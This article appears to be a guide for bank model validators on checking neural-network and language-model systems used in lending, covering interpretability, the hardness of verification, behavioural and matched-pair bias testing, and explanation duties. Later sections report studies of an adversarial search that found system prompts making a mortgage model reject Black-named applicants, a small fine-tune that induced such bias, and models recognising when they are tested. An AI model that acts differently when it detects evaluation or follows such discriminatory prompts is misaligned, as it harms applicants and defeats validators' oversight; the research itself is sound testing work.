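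Some of the apparent mixing also comes from words with two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied units that activate for "bank" both as a lender and as the side of a river. In nine models with up to 70 billion weights, two uses of the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. A unit that seems to combine lending with rivers may therefore just detect the word "bank".

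The cause matters to researchers who build tools to recover concepts from activations, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), because these tools usually assume superposition. It matters less to a validator, because in all three cases the unit does not correspond to one fact about a borrower.

### What the weights leave out

A reply also depends on text outside the weights. A bank usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every letter. The transformer processes these instructions as more tokens and mixes them with the letter through attention, and they can act like z in the toy network. If the bank instructs the model to report signs of vulnerability, a mention of illness may move to the top of the summary, but if the bank instructs it to leave out health information, that mention may disappear. An employee can rewrite the instructions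 in a minute without changing the weights.

Many firms also connect the model to a search system that finds relevant passages in their own documents and adds them to the input. If the bank changes its late-payment policy, the model may draft different replies the same day. Some systems also let the model call tools, such as a calculator or a customer database, and add the result to the input as text. If the database returns the wrong balance, the reply will probably contain it, however good the weights are.

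The random draw has its own settings. The most common is temperature, a number the software divides the scores by before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", the probability of "Yes" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. How often customers with the same letter would get the same answer therefore depends on these settings as well as on the weights.

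A system prompt can change how a generative model treats a missed payment, so a validator's conclusion under one system prompt may not hold under another. A scorecard is also used with rules outside its coefficients, such as the score required for approval and when staff may override it, but a validator can examine these separately because they don't change how many points the scorecard deducts for a missed payment.

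### Determining an answer and showing it

Once the full input, the settings and the random numbers are fixed, a generative model's weights determine its output, apart from small rounding differences between computers. A validator who has the weights can calculate that output for any letter.

All of this is true, but the calculation consists of running the model on the letter, and a bank that has never seen the weights can get the same answer by sending the letter to the vendor. Either way, it is a behavioural test of one letter. A scorecard coefficient shows the direction of an effect for every applicant without any test. A transformer's weights also determine, for every possible letter, whether a foreign-sounding name would change the summary, but the validator cannot find that answer by looking at them.

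Arithmetic has simpler examples of the same gap. The number 8,051 has exactly two prime factors, but hardly anyone can tell by looking at it that they are 83 and 97. Finding them takes calculation. Similarly, anyone who works through the four cases can get a complete answer about x from the toy network's weights. The information is in the weights, and the open issue is how much computation it takes to extract it. Computer scientists have studied this by proving how hard such questions can become.

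A validator who has the weights can run the model and also compute the exact slope of its output at a particular input. This slope works like a coefficient for that input alone. In the toy network with x at 0.5, the slope is +1 when z is 1 and −1 when z is 0. Each value holds only while the same units stay on.

A validator can also set a single weight to zero, run text through the model and see where its predictions change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of weights in four small models. A language model then wrote a short rule for where each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for only 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights in two ordinary models. The figures were 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights in two models whose developers had forced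 about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. Even with a reliable rule, a validator would know only when a weight matters, for instance near words such as "called" and "shouted", and not the direction of its effect.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can interpret weights. The researchers split all the weights of a small language model into simple parts that add up to the original, rather than examining weights one at a time. They looked for a split in which the model needs only a few parts for any given input, so that removing any combination of the others leaves its output almost unchanged. Many of the parts had a recognisable function, such as helping to close brackets or to choose between "his" and "her". The researchers then edited some parts by hand, which changed how the model predicted words for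 emotions, as intended.

This is progress on reading weights, and it shows that well-chosen combinations of weights can avoid the difficulty with single weights. However, the researchers had to run the model on a large amount of text to find the parts and learn what they did, so their account of each part depends on that text. Their model has 67 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many.

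## Could more computing power or better mathematics settle the matter from the weights?

A positive coefficient on missed payments proves that an extra missed payment never lowers a scorecard's predicted risk. The equivalent property for a neural network is monotonicity. A network is monotonic in missed payments if increasing their number, with all other inputs fixed, never lowers its output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines monotonicity this way over any input range the user chooses, and notes that regulation requires it in credit scoring and insurance pricing.

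Given enough time, a computer can always find the answer for a ReLU network. Once we fix which hidden units are on, the network becomes a linear formula whose slope we can read. A program could go through every combination of on and off units, as with the four cases of the toy network, and check the slope in each combination that some input can produce. The obstacle is time, because 300 hidden units allow up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

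### Why nobody expects a shortcut

Anyone can prove that a network is not monotonic by producing two inputs for which the output goes the wrong way. A computer can check such a pair quickly, but finding one, or proving that none exists, may take far longer. Problems like this belong to a class called co-NP, in which a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in the class are called co-NP-complete. If any of them had a fast method, with a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem in the class would have one, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open, as Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

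Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking monotonicity in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Katz and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

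The usual way to prove such a result is to build a network around a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a number of statements, each of which may be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". A condition holds if at least one of its three parts does. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes every condition hold at once. Wurm's 2026 paper turns any such puzzle into a ReLU network:

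1. Each statement becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each condition, a few units add up its three parts and cap the total at 1, which gives 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
3. The next unit adds up these values and subtracts one less than the number of conditions. With 400 conditions it computes 400 − 399 = 1 if they all hold. If any condition fails, the result is zero or negative, and ReLU makes it zero. Call the unit's activation g.
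4. The output is ReLU(g − t), where t is one more input, between 0 and 1.

If the puzzle has no solution, g is always 0, so the output is 0 for every t and never falls. If the puzzle has a solution, g is 1 for that choice of inputs, and the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. The argument also holds for inputs between 0 and 1, because Wurm proves that rounding them to 0 or 1 never reduces the number of conditions that hold. The network is therefore monotonic in t exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check monotonicity would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

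A puzzle with 100 statements and 400 conditions gives a network of only about 1,200 units, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to mark the statements true or false. Every unit has a single, plain meaning. A validator could understand each weight perfectly and still not know whether the output can ever fall, so better labels for a network's units would not by themselves solve the problem.

Other questions a validator might ask are similarly hard. One is whether changing a protected trait, such as sex, ever changes the decision when all other inputs stay the same. Wurm shows that this is also co-NP-complete when the trait is a single input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to explain a decision, for example by finding the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse it. A computer can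 find this number quickly for a linear model, but the problem is NP-complete for a network with hidden layers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the search for circuits (small parts of a network that account for some behaviour) are intractable, though some more modest ones are not.

### What the hardness results leave open

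These results all concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a bank's credit model might still be easy to check because it was not trained to encode a logic puzzle.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tested whether networks that are hard to verify depend on the exact values of their weights, by adding a small random amount to every weight of a network built from a puzzle. The right answer to the verification question almost always stayed the same, so under a standard assumption no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the theorem does not show how often a bank would meet a hard one. Someone could also deliberately build a network with behaviour that, under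 standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection would find.

A network with few inputs is much easier to check. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, it has at most 5,051 combinations of units to check, because most combinations can never occur. With a dozen inputs, like the scorecard, the limit is about 1.2 × 10^15. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need 38 years, and a thousand such computers would need two weeks. More computing power could therefore settle the matter for this network, but a second hidden layer of the same size would roughly square the limit and make checking impractical again.

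In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that no cleverer method can avoid this growth, under a standard assumption called FPT ≠ W[1]. The running time must depend on the network's size raised to a power that keeps growing with the number of inputs. They also proved a stronger result, that going through all the combinations is essentially the best possible method, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed this hypothesis in 1999. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n statements grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

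The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by AI, that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a running time whose exponent is proportional to n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n.

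The results on monotonicity stand, because NP-hardness and co-NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. The first result of Froese and colleagues also stands, because the new algorithms do not affect FPT ≠ W[1]. Their second result has lost its support, but Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a replacement hypothesis about finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. Froese and colleagues built their proof on a version of that problem, so their bound should also follow from the replacement. More generally, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990.

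The new algorithms will not help anyone verify a network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the 3-SAT programs already in use. It also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many statements.

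### What verifiers have proved

Practical tools avoid checking most of the combinations. *Reluplex* first ignores the ReLU rule and solves only the linear part of the problem, then uses the solution to work out limits on each unit's input. In the toy network, for example, if z is 1 and x lies between 0 and 1, the first unit's input is never negative and the second's is never positive. This settles both units and leaves one case instead of four. *Reluplex* splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for units it cannot settle this way.

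Katz and colleagues used this method on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The researchers proved several properties of these networks, for instance that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advice to the pilot. The networks had few inputs, each a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed.

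Tools have improved since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The 2022 round already included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But for networks that large, the tool usually has to prove only that small changes to one particular image cannot change its label. A similar proof about one applicant would not tell a validator how the network treats the next one. Monotonicity covers every applicant, so the tool has far more combinations to rule out.

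Language models are much harder to check. Even the smallest GPT-2 has over 120 times as many hidden units as one of the aircraft networks, and GPT-3 has more than 1,000 times as many weights as the image classifier from the 2022 round. Their attention layers also multiply activations by each other and use a smooth exponential formula, so fixing which units are on no longer leaves a linear problem. Wurm shows that, for networks with the usual smooth curves in place of ReLU, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as a broad class of problems about equations in real numbers. Existing checkers therefore either handle only networks made of straight pieces or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

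*Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper on verifying transformers, describes the alternatives researchers offer at the scale of large language models. Some methods certify a filter placed around the model, some give statistical guarantees for a given distribution of prompts, and some monitor the model's actions against explicit rules while it runs. A bank may find any of these useful, but none proves what the transformer itself will do in the worst case.

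### Networks that are monotonic by design

A developer can avoid the hard check by building a network that cannot break the rule. If every weight on every path from missed payments to the output is zero or positive, an extra missed payment can never reduce the input to any unit on those paths. ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so the network's output cannot fall. The validator only has to check the signs of these weights, which is almost as easy as reading a scorecard.

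The rule on signs is stricter than it needs to be. For positive x, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals x, which always rises, but it breaks the rule because of the minus sign. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that some monotonic functions of n inputs need a depth of at least n if all the weights are non-negative, whereas an ordinary network can compute them with a depth of two. Developers can also train a network normally, search for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity and retrain it on them, but the validator then needs a separate proof that no such pairs remain.

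Monotonic networks suit scorecard data, whose values can be ranked from low to high. Those that researchers have tried on loan data are small, typically with hundreds or thousands of weights. The method does not carry over to a borrower's letter, because words such as "missed" and "paid" cannot be ranked this way. A developer could force the output to rise with one of the numbers in a token's embedding, but that number has no fixed meaning, so the guarantee would not cover anything a lender cares about.

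### No formula for "treats applicants alike"

Even if someone invented a verifier fast enough for a large language model, the validator would still have to give it a property to prove, defined as precisely as monotonicity. This is easy for a credit model with an input for sex, because the validator can require that the decision stay the same when only that input changes.

A letter has no such input. A borrower's origin may show in a name, a mention of a mosque, a turn of phrase or a cousin in Lagos who sends money. If the validator changes only the name, the rest of the letter may still reveal the borrower's origin, but changing everything connected with origin may also remove the cousin's money, which affects the borrower's ability to repay. Someone has to decide which letters count as the same request from different people, and no formula does this for all possible letters.

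The output raises the same problem. Requiring identical summaries would be too strict, because two summaries can use different words and treat the borrowers equally well. But a difference of one word, such as "claims" instead of "says", can make a loan officer trust one borrower less. Wurm makes a similar point about networks with numerical inputs. If a private input is correlated with anything else in the training data, the trained network will fail a test that allows the input no influence at all, usually by a margin too small to matter. People want the input to have no appreciable influence, which is even harder to check.

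A validator could use a second language model to judge whether two letters, or two summaries, are equivalent. The proof would then be about agreement with the second model, which the bank would also need to validate. The validator could instead write a narrow, fully precise property, for example that the answer to a yes-or-no question stays the same when any of 200 names appears in any of 1,000 fixed letters. This has only 200,000 cases, so the bank can run them all and needs no proof from the weights.

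## How much can testing a model's behaviour establish?

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank can run one on a vendor's model without seeing the weights. With 200 names and 1,000 fixed letters, a validator can try every combination, but few questions about a generative model can be settled with so few cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. A test of a model that reads free text therefore nearly always covers only a sample of possible inputs, and how much it establishes depends on how the validator chose the sample.

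### Scoring against known answers

In the most familiar kind of test, the validator runs the model on inputs with known right answers and counts the errors. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for mortgage work, *MortarBench*, from 47 questions that users had asked a working loan chatbot, such as which deposits on a bank statement count as large. For each question they generated four sets of documents and edited them to fit an answer chosen in advance. If the chosen answer was three "buy now, pay later" purchases, a program added or deleted purchases until the statement had three. The best of seven models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave exactly the right answer 78% of the time. On yes-or-no questions alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97%.

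A validator can estimate a model's failure rate from the errors found in testing, and can still put an upper bound on it if there are none. Suppose a bank has a model summarise 3,000 letters and every summary is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. This is about 5% at p = 0.1%, and smaller at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this bound.

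| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank whose model had no failures on 3,000 test letters could still see up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. If one of the 3,000 had failed, that upper limit would be about 1,600.

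The bound does not depend on how many inputs are possible, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But it holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the letters the bank will receive. To measure how far their own tests were from independent, Toles and colleagues gave the models two versions of the documents for each question and answer. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to be wrong on the second version when it had been wrong on the first as when it had been right. For the other models the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8. If a validator makes 3,000 tests by writing 100 variations on each of 30 letters, the result may be little more informative than 30 tests, which would give a bound of 9.5%.

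### Rewording an input, or running it again

A rewording test needs no known answer. The validator changes something that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a letter or the order of its facts, and checks that the output stays the same in substance. The validator can also change something that should matter, such as adding a missed payment, and check that the output changes in the expected direction. This second check comes closest to reading the sign of a scorecard coefficient, but it covers only one letter at a time.

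Wording alone can change a model's decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite synthetic loan applications in a more formal or less formal tone, keeping the finances the same. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved the formal applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often. The bank's own instructions also need to be tested in different wordings. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) found that none of six models treated men and women differently under the set-up an auditor would normally use, but three did under other prompts.

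Because the model draws tokens at random, a validator also has to run the same input repeatedly and look at the spread of results. In a small example from *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o ten times how well an advertisement for small personal loans matched a search. When the search mentioned females, the model rated the match "fair" all ten times. When it mentioned males, the model rated the match "good" eight times and "fair" twice. If those proportions are typical, a single run of each search would miss the difference one time in five.

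Rare outputs take more runs to detect. If a model gives a wrong reply in one run out of ten on average, a validator who does ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Averages can hide such replies. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers, includes a sample report on a system whose mean score for faithfulness to its sources is 0.88 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a pass mark of 0.85. The mean passes, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of runs fall below the pass mark. The article therefore calls for the range, the worst outcomes and the number of breaches as well as the mean.

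A validator can avoid repeating each test by setting the temperature to zero, but the results then apply only to a system that is also used at temperature zero.

### Matched pairs

Matched-pair tests come from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical CVs under different names and counted the replies. For a language model, the validator copies an application, changes one attribute, runs both versions and records whether the decisions differ. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that this test gives stronger evidence about a model than about a person. A loan officer cannot judge the same applicant twice with no memory of the first time, but when a model runs without randomness, any difference within a pair must be an effect of the change.

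Pairs in which both applications get the same decision add nothing to the gap between the groups. The usual statistical check, McNemar's test, therefore uses only the pairs with different decisions. If neither group has an advantage, these should split about evenly. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a study by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The model made different decisions in 22 pairs, approving only the application with the white name in 12 and only the one with the Black name in 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time.

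This is good evidence against a large gap but weaker evidence against a small one, since the counts are compatible with any true gap from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of white ones. The outcome also depended on the name for 22 applicants, even though neither group came out clearly ahead. A validator who cares about each customer should report the total number of disagreements as well as how many favoured each group.

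The number of pairs a test needs depends on the two kinds of disagreement. Let a be the share of pairs in which only the first version succeeds and b the share in which only the second does. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real gap four times out of five, the number is approximately

(1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²))² ÷ (a − b)²

If a is 3% and b is 2%, this gives about 3,900 pairs. Halving the gap by raising b to 2.5% increases the number of pairs to about 17,300.

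A test that compares many groups on many outputs will also find gaps by chance. With 36 comparisons and no real differences, a validator who uses the 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, but a stricter threshold makes small real gaps harder to detect.

The applications in each pair must also differ only in the attribute being tested. Arcuschin and colleagues had one language model write the altered applications and a second model check them. After the check, they dropped 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because the rewriting had changed other things too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a similar fault in their own work. In a side experiment on job applications, two reworded instructions each seemed to make the model give lower scores to applications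 with Black names, in one case by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the schedule for assigning names had put those names on weaker applications. When the names were compared on the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

### What matched pairs have found in lending

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the first such audit of language models in lending. They took 1,000 real applications from the records that US mortgage lenders must disclose, and made six versions of each by combining a stated race, Black or white, with one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as a 120-point drop in credit score. It also proposed interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. When the researchers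 told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%.

A lender is unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), also tested borrowers' names and cities as signals of race. The effects were much smaller. According to slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), typically Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points, and cities with many Black residents lowered them by 0.3 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. Interest rates still rose by 0.10 points for the names and 0.06 points for the cities. Cook and Kazinnik stated race outright to open models from 2024 and found larger gaps than those in historical lending data.

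Results for newer models are mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a gap after correction. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on up to 2,500 loan applications and counted only the effects that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6 points, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues had found for GPT-4 Turbo.

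The largest recent gaps appear in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a copy that used the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The copies differed only in the share of minority residents and the neighbourhood's relative income, which the researchers matched to within 10%. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. But Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap in the same model when only the names differed.

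The two studies also used different prompts and applications, so the choice of signal may be only part of the explanation. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which changing the signal for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. Agarwal and colleagues also left out credit scores, which the public records lack, and a model with little financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. All four models they tested were small.

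The result of a test also depends on which outputs the validator compares. Mistral 7B, another model that Agarwal and colleagues tested, denied almost the same share of originals and copies, so a validator who compared only decisions would have passed it. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave the reason "Other", which is of little use to an applicant, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies.

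A bank also cannot assume that a fairness instruction will work as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighbourhood data cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but giving it the role of a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues sent these prompts in a format the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. A bank should therefore treat a matched-pair result as applying only to the model, prompt, signal and kind of output tested, and test the combination it plans to use.

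Lenders do not normally let language models approve mortgages, and Bowen and colleagues chose the task as a test bed. Banks are more likely to use the models to read documents, where names can also affect the output. Toles and colleagues inserted payments from various people and companies into bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models picked out 15.7% of payments with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Four of the models picked out every payment with an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name in its own script. A loan officer who relied on the models' answers would ask some customers for more paperwork because of their payers' names.

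### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, the validator looks for inputs that make the model fail, instead of sampling typical ones. A person or a second model can do the searching. Tripathy and Buckmann used a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, to propose system prompts for their mortgage underwriter. They scored each prompt by how far it lowered approvals for Black names while leaving those for white names roughly unchanged, then had the larger model build on the highest-scoring ones.

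After one search, the underwriter approved 37.6% of new applications with white names and 10.0% of otherwise identical ones with Black names. The prompt selected by that search did not mention race, but called for applicants whose presentation, including name and region, reflected "social credibility". The weakest of the four searches produced a gap of 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers openly asked the underwriter to deny Black applicants, it refused.

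The same model had treated the two groups almost equally in 1,500 ordinary pairs, so the search found a failure that sampling under one prompt could not. The bank's own staff could trigger it by accident, since a manager might well write an instruction about "community stability" with no thought of race. But a search does not give a failure rate, because the inputs it finds are not a random sample of the inputs the bank will receive. If a search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have been too poor to find them.

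A validator can get some idea of which failures a test would detect by planting some. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes, and their search for biases found 34 of the 40 they had planted. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their data on medical cases. They measured a gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Planted failures show how sensitive a method is only to the kinds of failure someone thought to plant.

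### When a second model does the grading

People take a long time to read thousands of summaries, so validators often have another language model grade them. The validators write down the criteria, for instance that a summary must include every request the borrower makes, and the grader compares each summary with the letter it summarises. Informa Connect's article says that this grader needs its own validation file, containing a comparison with expert judgements and tests of how much its grades depend on the wording of its instructions.

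Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 100 of 10,000 summaries are bad, it flags 80 of those and 198 good ones, or 2.78% of the total, when the true rate is 1%. A validator who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (2.78 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 1%. A clean result on 3,000 summaries supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.125%, instead of 0.1%, if the grader misses a fifth of failures.

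A grader's error rates have to be measured against human labels. Arcuschin and colleagues used a grader to decide whether a model's written reasoning cited a given attribute, and compared its decisions with human labels on 100 samples. It agreed with the labels on 84%, and the best alternatives reached 90%. A random sample of 100 would be of little use for the bank's summaries, because at a failure rate of 1% it would contain about one bad summary. The validator would need to collect bad summaries deliberately or write some.

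The grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, particularly if both come from one developer, and omissions from a summary will then be missed. Using a different developer's model helps, as does having people check a random sample of the summaries that passed. Graders that compare two answers side by side can also be influenced by the order of the answers. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, the first of four applicants gained an estimated 0.11 positions just from being listed first, a larger effect than the estimate for any demographic group. A validator can show the grader each pair in both orders and average the results.

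### Test letters and real letters

A failure rate measured on test letters applies to real letters only if the two are alike. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that a test on the wrong population can overstate or understate the gap between groups. Invented letters tend to be tidier than real ones, so it is better for a bank to sample letters from its own customers, where privacy rules allow it.

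Even a perfectly random sample gives little information about small groups. If 1% of letters mention a bereavement, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. If all 30 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for bereaved customers is still 9.5%. In a stratified sample, the validator draws a set number of letters from each group. Drawing 300 letters about bereavement, for example, lowers the bound to 1% if they all pass. To get the overall failure rate, the validator weights each group's failure rate by its share of real letters.

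Stratifying works only for groups that someone thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest what to test, which turned up things that earlier lists had missed, such as formal tone, but they acknowledge that their method cannot find a bias nobody proposes. Live monitoring can pick up some of the rest, because real customers send letters that no tester imagined, but staff need a good way to choose what to check. If one summary in 1,000 is bad and staff reread 200 at random each month, they will find none in about four months out of five. Complaints, corrections by loan officers and a grader's flags are better places to look, although by then the failure has already reached someone.

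Monitoring alone does not show how the model would have treated the same customer under another name. To find out, the bank can take a sample of this week's incoming letters, change the names and run the copies through the model, without sending the results to anyone.

### When the system changes

A test result describes the system as it was when it was tested. An employee may later edit the system prompt, or a vendor may update the model, and even a small change to the weights can matter. Tripathy and Buckmann trained just 5,888 added weights in a model with 12 billion, using 500 pairs of applications, and the model then rejected applications with Black names far more often than those with white names. They did this on purpose, but their experiment shows that a very small change can invalidate an earlier test result.

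The remedy is to test again after each change. Informa Connect's article lists events that should trigger retesting, including a new prompt, new source documents, a new kind of customer and a change of grader. Once a bank has automated its tests, repeating them takes fairly little effort. Testing 3,900 matched pairs takes 7,800 runs, far fewer than the 40,000-plus requests Vohra and Ravikiran made for one study. The validator should withhold some of the test letters from the developers. If developers adjust a prompt until it passes a particular set, passing that set is little evidence of how the model will handle other letters.

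### Models that recognise a test

Using tests to predict how a model will behave in use also assumes that it behaves the same way in both. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, says that during some tests the model remarked that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would pass every test it recognised, so running more of those tests would not reveal the problem.

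Vohra and Ravikiran studied this by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asking what the request had been for. When the request had been to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was 2%, and for single applications it was zero. When they instead offered the models a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of requests with no demographic difference.

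It is unclear whether recognising the test changed the models' decisions. They ranked all four applicants equal whenever only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so they may have been giving equal ranks to any applications that were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran also cite Lukk (2026), a study of charitable aid in which gaps between groups were several times larger when the test was disguised.

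A validator can make tests harder for the model to distinguish from live use by submitting real letters, one at a time, with the same system prompt and settings. If the model does noticeably worse on live letters than on similar test letters, that is a warning sign. Neither precaution can prove that the model will handle the next letter as it handled the test letters.

### Narrowing the permitted use

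A bank can also reduce what the tests have to establish. For example, it could have the model sort each letter into one of ten categories, such as "asks for more time" or "reports a death", instead of summarising it. People can agree on the right category for most letters, so the validator can score the model without using a second model as a grader. Ordinary software can reject any output not on the list, and the bank can send letters in other languages, or of unusual length, straight to its staff. Under guidance for insurance supervisors, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, an AI system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should similarly fail safely or pass the case to a person.

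Limiting how the bank uses the model makes it less useful, and the limits last only as long as staff respect them. Informa Connect's article warns of systems approved for drafting that later begin to inform decisions. If loan officers start to treat "asks for more time" as a sign of a bad risk, the model is helping to decide who gets credit, though the bank has tested it only for sorting letters.

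## Can a generative model's output be explained to the person it affects?

When a bank uses a model's output to help decide who gets credit, it may owe reasons to the people it turns down. An applicant asks for less than a validator, who has to judge how the model will treat all future customers. The applicant wants to know what counted against one application, which the bank already has and can run through the model as often as it likes.

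### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. "Too many missed payments" can therefore be enough if missed payments were a principal reason.

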